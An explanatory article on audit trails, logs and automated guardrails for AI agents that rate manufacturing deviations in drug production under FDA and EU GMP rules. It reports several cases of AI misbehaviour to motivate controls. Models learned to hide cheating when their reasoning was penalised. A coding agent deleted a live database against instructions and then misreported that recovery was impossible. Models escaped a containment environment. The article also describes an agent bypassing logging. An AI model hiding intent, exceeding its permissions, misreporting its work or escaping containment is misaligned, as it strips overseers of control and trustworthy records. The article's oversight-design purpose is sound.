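FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) gives the example of liquid chromatography, which separates a sample into its ingredients and shows each as a peak on a chart. An analyst can make a peak look smaller or larger by reprocessing the data, so the audit trail should include who ran the test and when, the settings used to measure the peaks, and the reason for any reprocessing.

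The European Commission's consultation draft of Annex 11 is more detailed. When a user changes a value, the software must record the old and new values and prompt the user for a reason. Nobody may edit the audit trail. If it can be switched off, only an administrator who takes no part in GMP work may do so, and this must create an entry.

The draft seems to have been written with human users in mind, since it requires software to log "all manual user interactions", and an agent's actions are not manual. The draft Chapter 4 helps to close this gap by requiring companies to be able to identify the individual or computerised system that performed a task or changed a record.

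Standard audit trails also mainly track changes to records, but an agent can make a mistake without changing any. Kayla Britt gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online of an agent that checked a batch against the limits for the wrong tablet strength. An ordinary audit trail might include the agent's conclusion but not the document it had opened.

The draft Annex 11 requires a personal account for every user who can change data or settings, with no more privileges than the job needs. FDA objects to shared logins because they hide who acted, and each agent needs its own account for the same reason. If an agent that retrieves documents shares a login with one that rates deviations, investigators may be unable to tell which of them changed a batch's status. eCFR's *§ 211.68 Automatic, mechanical, and electronic equipment* allows only authorised personnel to change master production records, so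 neither agent should have permission to edit one.

Part 11 defines an electronic signature as the legally binding equivalent of an individual's handwritten one. Each signature belongs to one person, and the signed record must include that person's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. If the company removed the reviewer but left her login in the pipeline to keep the old approval screen working, its files would show her approving 5,000 ratings a year that she never saw.

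The company should instead attribute each rating to a specific version of the pipeline, without a signature. The person who is responsible for the pipeline can sign the decision to put that version into use. Where GMP requires a person's signature on an individual record, the pipeline has to stop until someone signs.

### When the "person" in a batch record is a machine

US rules require a batch record to identify the people who perform and check each significant step. In 1982 FDA explained what to record when a computer does the work, and it reissued the policy as FDA's *CPG Sec. 425.500 Computerized Drug Processing* (1987). The agency reasoned that the record exists to show that each step happened properly, and that a computer might provide as much assurance as a person, or more. The manufacturer may then not need to record every check, provided that it meets three conditions:

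- It documents that the program contains adequate checks, and how the program performed.
- It validates the program's performance.
- It records specific checks at the first step, any branching steps and the last step.

This works well for a sterilisation cycle, in which the program heats the load, adds time if the temperature drops, and stops. The record needs entries for the start, the decision to add time, and the end. An agent decides what to do next after almost every step, so nearly all its steps are branching steps, and the same policy would require a log of almost everything it does.

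FDA also expects the manufacturer to show that the computer examines the same conditions a person would, and at least as accurately. Comparing the pipeline's final ratings with those of quality staff tests only accuracy. If the staff look at laboratory results and the pipeline reads only the incident description, the pipeline does not meet this standard, even if its ratings have matched theirs so far.

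The company could not use the policy to leave people out of the batch record altogether. eCFR's *§ 211.188 Batch production and control records* (1978), as FDA amended it in 2008, requires the record to identify the person who checks any significant step performed by automated equipment. The amended regulation is binding and newer than the policy, which is only guidance.

### Applying ALCOA+ to an agent

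MHRA considers data more at risk in complex, inconsistent processes with open-ended and subjective outcomes than in simple, well-defined tasks. Using an agent to rate deviations fits the riskier description.

For a rating to be attributable, the record has to identify the agent, its version, its account, and the person or event that started the run; an entry that reads only "AI" is not enough. When one agent passes work to another, the record also needs an entry for the hand-off. VITAL has a similar traceability requirement.

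Legibility can be a problem because retrieval software often represents documents as long lists of numbers. The log should hold the passage the agent retrieved as text an inspector can read.

FDA expects laboratories to save chromatography data after each injection, rather than after the whole set, so that records are contemporaneous. The pipeline should likewise log each tool call as it happens. If the agent writes up its work only at the end, it may leave out a step, and if it crashes halfway, there will be no record.

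The original record of an incident is the operator's report, not the agent's summary. If the agent condenses its notes during a long investigation, the log should keep the full notes as well.

An entry can be accurate even when the decision it records is wrong. If deviation 4127 was high risk, "The pipeline rated deviation 4127 minor at 10:42" is still an accurate record of a bad rating. But an entry that reads "Laboratory result checked" is false if the agent never opened the result.

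A complete record includes failures. FDA requires companies to keep invalidated test results, and to investigate and justify aborted injections. It prohibits "testing into compliance", or repeating a test until it passes. If somebody submits a deviation report to the pipeline three times, the log should include all three ratings and any run that crashed.

Consistency requires fixed names and synchronised clocks. An agent might call the same site "Plant 2" in one entry and "packaging" in another, so a search for either name would miss some entries. If two servers' clocks differ by five minutes, the pipeline may appear in the log to have released a batch before it rated the deviation.

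Records also have to last longer than most AI models stay on sale. Under the draft Chapter 4, manufacturers must keep batch documents for one year after the batch expires or five years after its certification, whichever is longer. If a manufacturer certifies a batch in January 2027 and the batch expires in January 2030, it must keep the records until January 2032. The supplier may have withdrawn the model by then, so the log has to make sense to someone who cannot rerun the model.

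The log is available only if staff can search and sort it. The draft Annex 11 rules out copies in flat, locked files. If a supplier stores the log, the contract should let the company recover its data when the service ends.

### What a sufficient log holds

A sufficient log lets someone reconstruct a decision without asking the agent. For example, if the pipeline rated a deviation minor after a batch of 5 mg tablets exceeded its temperature limit during mixing, the log should be enough to reconstruct how it reached that rating.

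| What the log holds | Example | What investigators can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The operator's report and temperature readings, exactly as received | Whether the agent had the right facts |
| Model version | The supplier's version number and all settings | Whether an update changed the rating |
| Prompt version | Instructions, version 14, with the approval date | Whether someone had changed the instructions |
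| Retrieved sources | The passage on mixing from the limits for the 10 mg tablet | Whether the agent used the right document |
| Tool calls | A request for laboratory results at 10:41, and the reply | What the agent actually did |
| Outputs | The rating, its explanation and the new batch status | What took effect |
| Blocked actions | An attempt to release the batch before a result arrived | Whether the agent tried to exceed its limits |

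The retrieved source shows the error because it covers the wrong tablet strength. An investigator with only the report and the rating would have to guess what went wrong.

FDA's older policies support keeping the model and prompt versions. Under *Sec. 425.100 Computerized Drug Processing; CGMP Applicability To Hardware and Software*, application software that performs a GMP function generally counts as a record, while the hardware counts as equipment. *CPG Sec. 425.300 Computerized Drug Processing* (1987) explains that the program embodies the manufacturing procedures and instructions. A prompt fits that description even better than computer code because it is a set of instructions in plain language. The quality unit could read and approve it like any other procedure.

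Blocked actions are easy to leave out of the log because nothing happened, but recording them can give early warning of a problem. Suppose the agent attempts 2 forbidden releases a month and a control blocks 99% of them. One gets through about every four years. If a model update raises attempts to 30 a month, one gets through about every three months. The company could see the increase in the log within weeks, probably before any batch was affected.

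### The event log and the model's account of its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they can also explain an answer afterwards. The log should keep this text, labelled as model-generated, but it is weaker evidence than the record of events. The software that receives a tool call can confirm it, but there is no comparable way to confirm a statement such as "I rated this minor because the seal was intact."

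In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to test questions. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had probably used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones.

Training can make a model's account less complete. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the written reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google uses the episode to explain why it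 does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had already tested such a penalty on purpose in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). When they penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating on coding tasks, it learned to hide its intent and often kept cheating. A drug company could cause a similar problem if it trained its agent to write explanations that inspectors like.

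The event log can disprove some of what a model writes. If the agent writes that it checked a laboratory result and the log has no request for it, the statement is false. But the log can't show how much weight the model gave to each thing it read. To find out, the company has to experiment. It could replace the word "sterile" with a neutral word in 100 old reports that the pipeline rated high risk, then run them again. If 60 ratings drop to minor, the pipeline depends heavily on that word, even if none of its explanations mention it.

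The draft Chapter 4 calls for a record of what influenced each decision at the time. For an agent, the company can reliably record what information the model received, but not which parts of it determined the rating. The model's written reasoning is still worth keeping because a shortcut mentioned there can lead staff to a fault, but reasoning that mentions no shortcut is only weak evidence that the model took none.

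### False records made by AI

AI systems can also damage the records they work on. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Laban, Schnabel and Neville had 19 models make long series of edits to documents from 52 professional fields. By the end, even the best models had corrupted an average of about 25% of the content. Even if an agent preserves 99% of a record each time it rewrites it, only about 82% survives after 20 rewrites. An agent should therefore add new entries without changing the old ones, as Part 11 already requires of people making corrections.

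Even software that only transcribes speech can invent text. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested OpenAI's speech recognition tool Whisper and found that about 1% of transcripts contained phrases or sentences nobody had spoken. At that rate, 5,000 dictated deviation reports would include about 50 with invented text, though newer tools may do better.

Anyone who has the recording can check a suspicious transcript against it. But the Associated Press reported in October 2024 that Nabla, which sold a medical transcription tool based on Whisper, erased the original audio, citing data safety. In a drug plant, the recording would be the original record, and a company that deleted it could no longer tell an operator's words from words the software made up.

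Agents also misreport their own actions. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin described how Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he could not restore the data. He also said that it had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. One user's experience cannot show how common such failures are. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would separate development databases from live ones. That remedy is sensible because it limits what the agent can reach instead of relying on better instructions.

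### Why an agent must not control its own audit trail

Lemkin could disprove the agent's statement by restoring the data himself. If an agent can edit its own log, investigators may have nothing independent to compare its statements with. It might delete old logs because someone asked it to free up disk space, or "correct" an entry because someone asked it to fix errors, without any motive to hide anything.

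FDA recommends that system administrators be independent of the people responsible for a record's content. The same separation can apply to an agent. All its requests should pass through other software that writes the log, and its account should have no permission to change entries or switch off logging. The company should also keep the log on a different system from the agent. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 first escaped the environment meant to contain them, so a log inside that environment might not have been safe.

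Software can make tampering detectable by giving each entry a checksum, a short code calculated from the entry and the checksum before it. If someone changes entry 500, its checksum no longer matches, and replacing that checksum makes the one for entry 501 wrong. An intruder would have to recalculate every later checksum to hide the change. The company can guard against that by regularly storing the latest checksum where the intruder cannot reach it.

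Checksums do not reveal events that never entered the log. An agent that found a password for the batch database could bypass the logging software. To detect this, the company can compare the log with the database's own audit trail. If the audit trail shows 420 changes of batch status in a month and the log accounts for 417, staff have to explain the other three.

### Whether a complete log amounts to oversight

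A complete and truthful log does not by itself give a company oversight of the pipeline, because looking up a decision later does not stop a wrong one from taking effect. If nobody reads the log before the batches ship, all 20 of the pipeline's misses take effect each year, instead of the 8 that get past the reviewer.

The log is more useful once a mistake has come to light. Suppose 5 of the 20 misses come from a packaging site, and a complaint leads the company to one of them. Staff can search for other low ratings from the same site and find the other four without reopening all 5,000 cases. Records can also discourage misconduct. Part 11 requires companies to hold people accountable for what they sign, to deter falsification. That may deter a manager from resubmitting a report to get a lower rating, but there is little reason to expect it to make an agent more careful.

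Regulators expect companies to review audit trails as well as keep them. FDA includes audit trails among the production records that the quality unit must review and approve. Under the European Commission's draft Annex 11, people who were not directly involved in the work should review the audit trail, normally before batch release. Reading every entry may not be effective, according to the draft, which calls for reviews that target the greatest risks, much like review by exception, and encourages the use of software tools.

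Reading every log would take more time than the human checkpoint the company wanted to remove. If one deviation's log takes 30 minutes to read carefully, a day's 20 logs take 10 hours. Reading a random tenth would take an hour a day and cover about 2 of the year's 20 misses. A reader who recognised 60% of the misses she saw would find about one a year, with a 29% chance of finding none in a given year.

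A targeted search can work much better for some errors. For example, staff could ask the software to list every site with 50 consecutive deviations and no high-risk rating. This search would take seconds and would probably have identified the packaging site at Sachin Bhandari's client within months, but someone would still have had to think of it, run it, and investigate the result.

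## Automated checks in place of a human reviewer

A log helps a company find mistakes after they have taken effect. To stop them beforehand without a reviewer, the company needs guardrails, which are separate controls that block, limit or escalate an AI system's outputs or actions. For example, the company could have a second AI rate every deviation, or it could compare each rating with laboratory results. In the constructed example, the reviewer catches 12 of the pipeline's 20 misses a year, so guardrails would have to catch at least 12 a year to match her.

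### Independent errors

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) defines two events as independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. Suppose the company tests a second AI on the year's 500 high-risk deviations, and it recognises 300 of them, or 60%. If its errors are independent of the pipeline's, it will also catch about 60% of the pipeline's 20 misses and leave about 8, the same number that get past the reviewer. If the two AIs tend to fail on the same reports, the second might catch only 30% of the misses and leave 14.

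The second AI could reach 300 by recognising 12 of the pipeline's misses and 288 of the other 480 deviations, or 6 of the misses and 294 of the others. The overall score is the same in both cases, so the company has to measure how many of the pipeline's misses the second AI catches.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of cases that two models both get wrong:

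both wrong = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

Here *p1* and *p2* are the two error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. If the pipeline misses 4% of deviations and the second AI misses 40%, the first term is 1.6%, or 8 deviations. A correlation of only 0.125 adds 1.2%, or another 6. At 0.25, the highest correlation these error rates allow, the second AI would catch none of the deviations the pipeline misses.

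A company can try to make a check more independent by using different staff, different software, or a method that fails for different reasons. Suppose an operator reports "small drip under valve, wiped up" and doesn't mention that the drip was above an open tank. Two people from different departments would probably both rate this as minor, and so would two AIs from different suppliers, because they would all read the same incomplete report. A laboratory test of the product doesn't depend on the report, so it could still detect contamination. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a system built in triplicate.

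### An experiment with 27 programs

The idea of running several programs and comparing their answers came from hardware, where duplicate parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that software doesn't automatically get the same benefit, because it fails from design faults rather than wear.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already run several million.

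The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they had failed independently, more than one would have failed in about 127 of the million tests. More than one actually failed in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed together in two of them.

A reliable program could still be useless for checking another. Program 7 failed 71 tests. Program 12, from the other university, passed 99.96% of all tests but also failed those 71, so it could not have corrected any of program 7's errors. Program 22 was the least reliable, with 9,656 failures, but it passed all 71 and would have exposed every one of those errors.

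About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Many of these shared faults came from gaps in the students' understanding. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but fails in borderline cases because computers keep only a limited number of digits.

Most of the students had little work experience, but the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused these critics of making inaccurate statements about it. The researchers had originally concluded only that engineers can't calculate the benefit of multiple programs by assuming independence. They didn't claim that multiple programs never help, and they limited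 the finding to the problem they had tested.

Engineers can't always settle the matter with more tests, either. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very low failure rates. The deviation pipeline provides 20 misses a year on which to test a checker. If a better model cut that to 4, collecting 20 would take five years, and the model would probably have changed again by then.

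### Shared errors among language models

Language models have made extra programs easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how people are again experimenting with many versions of the same program. A second opinion from another model is just as easy to get, but models often make the same mistakes.

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) later found that models that got a question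 wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

These shared errors distort the results when one model, called an AI judge, grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. It also underrates models more accurate than itself. If the company used a second AI to estimate the pipeline's miss rate, the estimate would leave out the misses the two shared, so the company still needs people or measurements to establish the correct ratings.

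Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were related, for instance whether one contradicted the other. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. Kohli converted the average correlation between the judges' errors, *φ*, into an effective number of independent votes:

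effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With *k* = 9 judges and *φ* = 0.391, the number of effective votes is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. With that correlation, no number of judges would provide more than 1 / 0.391, or 2.6 effective votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Kohli's questions were unusually contentious, since at least 80% of the people agreed on only 179 of 1,000. But even on those 179, the judges provided only 2.7 effective votes.

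A drug company may not avoid the problem by buying its second model from a different supplier. In Kohli's panel, the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly.

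Correlation between the models' errors accounted for about half of the shared errors in the experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, but it matters more when both models are accurate. If the pipeline and its checker each missed 4% of high-risk deviations, independent errors would lead to less than one shared miss a year. A correlation of 0.36 would lead to about 7.7, and a correlation of 0.26 to about 5.8. If those correlations held for deviation reports, choosing a checker from another model family would prevent about two shared misses a year.

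The rule for combining answers also matters. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%, though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The deviation pipeline can instead hold a batch whenever any model rates the deviation as high risk, so a high-risk deviation gets through only if every model misses it. As with repeated runs of a single model, this causes more false alarms, especially if the models wrongly flag different reports.

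How often all the models in a group fail together depends on the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 17 models in one test were wrong on 5.2% of mathematics problems, so no way of combining them could have solved those. In another test, at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of 130 graduate-level science questions. However, the questions were multiple choice, and among 52 models some will guess correctly. With only two possible ratings, a model that rated every deviation high risk would never miss a high-risk deviation, but it would be useless as a checker.

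The second AI should also rate each deviation before it sees the pipeline's rating. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model more readily adopts another system's wrong answer when that answer is a mistake the model was already likely to make. Showing the second AI the pipeline's rating first would therefore do the most harm on the reports where the company most needs a second opinion.

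### Whether an AI checker is worse than a colleague

Colleagues who check each other's work also share training, procedures and habits. In the case Sachin Bhandari describes in Pharmaceutical Online, the quality staff approved one wrong rating after another. People also made all the shared mistakes in Knight and Leveson's programs. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) points out that drug makers have always relied on people who reach different conclusions from the same information on different days. GMP handles this by training people, monitoring them and making a named person accountable. By this argument, a company that trusts one employee to check another has no reason in principle to reject an AI that checks an AI.

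Kohli's data suggest that people answer more independently of one another than models do. He estimated that ten human answers to the same questions contain 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as his nine models. But this comparison favours people, because the correct answer was by definition the one most people gave. His respondents also weren't colleagues, and staff who learned to rate deviations from the same manual at the same plant would probably be less independent.

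Frank Henrichmann, who chairs the global steering committee for GAMP, raised another objection in an interview with O'Connell (2026), *Building Trust In AI for Computerized System Validation*. He considers a second model valuable only if it is genuinely different and is assigned to find faults in the first model's work. Otherwise, he argues, it only looks like a second opinion, which is worse than having none because people feel safe. That is true if the company relaxes its other controls, but if it changes nothing else, even a checker that catches 30% of the misses prevents 6 a year.

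An AI's blind spots can also spread further than a person's. A reviewer who doesn't understand packaging affects only the reports she reads, while a model with the same weakness affects every site that uses it. A human reviewer can also phone the operator and ask where the drip was. A company could let the AI question the operator too, which would probably make it more independent than switching suppliers would.

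The comparison depends on measured catch rates. A second AI that catches 30% of the misses leaves 14, which is worse than the 8 left by the reviewer in the example. But a reviewer who caught only about 20%, as the inexperienced radiologists did when given wrong suggestions, would leave 16. The company can compare the reviewer and the second AI fairly by giving both the same set of known misses.

### What different checks can catch

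A second model is only one possible guardrail. Others use less AI or none.

| Check | Errors it can catch | Errors it cannot catch | What to do when it gives no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Missing results, wrong documents, values above a limit | Serious events that break no rule | Hold the batch if data are missing |
| Physical measurements | Faults in the product, however the operator described them | Faults outside the test or the sample | Hold the batch until there is a valid result |
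| A second AI model | Misses caused by the first model's own weaknesses | Misses that both models share | Treat disagreement as high risk |
| Statistical monitoring | Patterns, such as a site with no high-risk ratings | A single wrong rating | Keep people reviewing sites with too few cases |
| Abstention | Mistakes the model makes with low confidence | Mistakes it makes with high confidence | Hold the batch for another check or a person |
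| Limits on actions and speed | Forbidden actions and sudden surges | Wrong decisions within the limits | Make excess cases wait |

Fixed rules work best when the company's documents contain the answer. Henrichmann distinguishes between checking for a missing reference, which software can do reliably, and judging whether a deviation is significant, which he thinks calls for more human effort. A rule that compares the tablet strength in the batch record with the strength in the document the agent opened would catch the mistake in Kayla Britt's example every time. But a fixed rule can't flag a drip above an open tank as serious unless someone thought of drips beforehand.

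Physical measurements fail for different reasons from a language model, which makes them the most independent check in the table. But a sterility test of 20 bottles usually misses rare contamination, as the infusion outbreak showed. Measurements are better at detecting faults that affect the whole batch, such as too little active ingredient. They can also supply correct answers for testing the AI. In its draft Annex 22, PIC/S allows labels on test data to be verified with validated equipment and laboratory tests, as well as by experts.

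Statistical monitoring takes time to reveal a pattern. A packaging site with 250 deviations a year produces 50 in about ten weeks. If the pipeline rates all 50 as minor and 10% are high risk, about 5 serious misclassifications will have taken effect before the pattern is clear.

Software can also test whether a model contradicts itself. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the test can detect an error without the right answer. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the test exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their text answers. The company could ask its pipeline, in separate runs, whether a deviation is high risk and whether it is not. But a model that has learned to treat packaging faults as minor would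 answer consistently and pass.

Combining checks creates the same difficulty as combining models. Suppose three checks each catch half of the pipeline's 20 misses. If the checks fail independently, an average of 2.5 misses remain (20 × 0.5³). If all three catch the same 10, the other 10 take effect. The company therefore has to test the checks together. Drapeau suggests basing this test on how sterile drug plants test their filling lines. Staff carry out all their normal tasks but fill the containers with a nutrient medium instead of the drug. The people, the room and the process then pass or fail as a whole. The company could similarly run known high-risk reports through the deviation pipeline's AI and all its guardrails, and count how many would have led to a release.

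### When nobody is waiting for an undecided case

Drapeau doubts that abstention, the "undecided" result in draft Annex 22, would work for language models, because a model can assign high probability to the words of a false statement, leaving no sign of uncertainty.

Gorbett and colleagues built detectors that use two models' internal activity to pick out the false claims among those both models had accepted. The best detector scored 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simpler score, based on how confident the classifiers were, reached 0.77. On kinds of data new to the detectors, scores fell to 0.64 to 0.66. Abstention is therefore likely to work least well when a new site or type of event appears. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model usually lacks.

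The company then has to choose what the software does with an undecided case. In the 1980s, Swedish railways controlled signals around Gothenburg with two separate programs, and according to Knight and Leveson, the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a similar disagreement disconnected the system that moved the slats and flaps, and the crew used backup procedures to land. Both designs worked without determining which program was right, because each system had a safe state to fall back on.

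For a drug batch, the nearest equivalent is to keep it on hold. If one undecided case arrives each working day and nobody handles them, 20 batches could be waiting after four weeks. If hospitals have only two weeks' stock of a medicine, the hold could harm patients. Releasing the batches automatically after a deadline would avoid the shortage but make abstention pointless, since faulty batches the check was undecided about would still be released eventually.

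Software can settle some undecided cases by collecting more evidence, such as a missing laboratory result or an extra test of the batch. A person must decide the rest by a deadline. This still saves most of the reviewer's time because she reads about one report a day instead of 20. But a company that plans to run the pipeline "without people" needs enough trained staff for those cases, including on days when a fault leaves every case undecided.

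### Delay and reversibility

Delaying each release gives other checks time to catch errors before they take effect. Suppose a faulty update makes the pipeline rate every high-risk deviation as minor, which produces about 2 misses each working day, and monitoring reveals the fault after five working days. Without a delay, all 10 misses have taken effect by then. If every release waits two working days, staff can cancel the last 4, and only 6 take effect. A five-day wait lets staff cancel all 10, but about 100 batches are then waiting at any time if each deviation affects a different batch.

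Waiting helps only if new information arrives in time. The pipeline's ordinary misses, which no later test or pattern reveals, would still take effect, two or five days later. A two-day wait is also too short for a sterility test that takes two weeks.

The easier an action is to reverse, the more the company can do to correct a mistake. It can undo a hold in seconds and bring a batch back from its own warehouse within hours. But suppose a wrongly released batch of 10,000 vials reaches hospitals after three days, and the hospitals then use 500 a day. If staff discover the mistake at the end of day seven, patients have already received about 2,000 vials, and a recall can recover at most 8,000. If the company had kept the batch in its own warehouse for that week, patients would have received none.

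The pipeline could therefore place holds and order tests immediately, while releases go through the delay and the other guardrails. Some actions that look safe need the same caution. Destroying a batch after a false alarm is as irreversible as injecting a vial, and it may harm patients if the medicine is scarce.

Delay and reversibility can only partly replace review because they reduce the harm from a mistake but don't ensure that anyone notices it. A reviewer who spots a high-risk deviation prevents the product's release, whereas a company that relies on a recall accepts that some patients may receive the product first.

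### The questions EMA put to experts

EMA held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 on whether guardrails could justify using language models in critical manufacturing decisions. The first day was open, and on the second the group drafting Annex 22 reviewed the contributions in private. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from three industry associations as leading all six topics, although regulators and academics were also invited.

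EMA asked how reliably guardrails can prevent, detect or contain invented data and wrong recommendations, and how a problem should reach a person in time when a guardrail fails. It also asked how much human oversight is still needed with guardrails in place, how to handle guardrails that a supplier controls, and how to keep a guardrail effective after the underlying model changes. The same checker may catch 60% of one model version's misses but 30% of the next version's.

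EMA asked what validation data, stress tests and failure analyses would show that a guardrail is reliable enough, and whether the experts could demonstrate that their own guardrails worked. Research on shared errors suggests that a supplier should at least report how many of the main model's misses the guardrail catches, on cases like the manufacturer's, and how many false alarms it raises. A guardrail's accuracy on ordinary cases is little indication of how many of those misses it will catch, as program 12 showed.

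EMA also asked whether there are critical decisions for which "no combination of guardrails and oversight would be sufficient", and whether some guardrails would take so much effort that companies should not use generative AI for the task. It expected the workshop to produce a report, but does not appear to have published the report or the experts' answers.

An interview in Bioprocess Online (2026) lists investigating deviations and making final release decisions among the tasks that still require people. Drapeau expects that even if EMA drops the ban, a qualified person will remain the last control, because no technical control can take over accountability for the decision. This argument establishes who is accountable for a release, but it doesn't show that the person would catch more errors than the guardrails.

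How far automated checks can replace a human reviewer probably depends more on the evidence available than on how critical the decision is. A cold-store alarm can be critical, but the company can check the pipeline's decision against recorded temperatures and stability data. If the operator's report leaves out the drip above the open tank and nothing else records it, no rule or second model will find it, and a laboratory sample may miss the contamination. A human reviewer with the same report would miss it too, unless she went to the production line and asked.

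## Removing review in stages: evidence from health care

The company in the constructed example can remove its reviewer in stages. At first, people review every decision before it takes effect. Later they review every decision after it takes effect, then only a sample, and eventually they may watch only trends, such as complaints or the share of cases rated high risk. The company decides in advance which results would justify moving to the next stage and which would make it return to an earlier one.

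Companies can easily neglect to set criteria for restoring human review. Suppose the pipeline acts alone but experts still rate every deviation afterwards. With about 125 high-risk deviations per quarter, a pipeline at the 1.6% limit misses 2 on average. If the company restores the reviewer after 5 or more misses in a quarter, a pipeline at the limit will trigger that rule by chance in about 5% of quarters. A pipeline with three times that miss rate will trigger it in 72% of quarters.

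### Laboratory results that no person releases

Hospital laboratories removed most case-by-case review long before language models existed. In autoverification, software sends a test result straight to the patient's doctor if the result passes a set of rules, and a technologist sees only the results that fail. The rules flag instrument errors, values outside the measurable range and implausible changes. If a patient's potassium was 4.1 yesterday and is 7.9 today, the software holds the result because the sample may be damaged or belong to someone else.

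*Autoverification in a core clinical chemistry laboratory at an academic medical center* (Krasowski et al., 2014) describes a laboratory that raised the share of results it released without staff checking them from 40% to 99.5% over 13 years. The laboratory started with simple rules and gradually added more sophisticated ones. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, requires the laboratory's director to approve autoverification. Staff must validate the rules, retest them after relevant changes, and be able to suspend them promptly.

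A release rate of 99.5% does not measure how many of the released results were wrong. Some errors produce ordinary-looking numbers. In 2017 the FDA warned that high doses of the vitamin biotin can distort certain tests, and reported the death of a patient whose test for heart damage was falsely low. A technologist who saw only that number would have been no better able than the software to detect the error.

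Machine learning can find some errors that people miss. In *Identifying mislabelled samples* (2021), Farrell had laboratory staff and several models look for simulated cases where a result belonged to another patient. The staff were right about 78% of the time and the best model about 92%. But real mislabelling is rare. If it affects 5 samples in 10,000 and a model wrongly flags 8% of the others, staff have to investigate about 800 false alarms to find 4 or 5 errors. To reduce the false alarms, a laboratory would have to make the model less sensitive, and it would then catch fewer errors.

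Laboratories also have an advantage that the deviation pipeline lacks. Staff run control samples of known concentration through each instrument, usually every day, so they keep comparing its output with correct answers even though nobody reviews most patients' results.

### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early treatment prevents much of the resulting blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that analyses photographs of the retina and determines whether the patient needs to see an eye specialist, without a clinician interpreting the images.

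The evidence came from a trial at ten primary care sites, which Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*. Of 819 patients with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease. The software detected 173 of them (87%, against a target of 85%) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%, against a target of 82.5%). With only 198 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly have been between about 82% and 91%.

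Experts at a separate reading centre determined the correct answers from wider photographs and retinal scans that the software did not have. The trial could therefore reveal disease that was not visible in the software's images, which a comparison with a doctor who looked at the same photographs could not have done.

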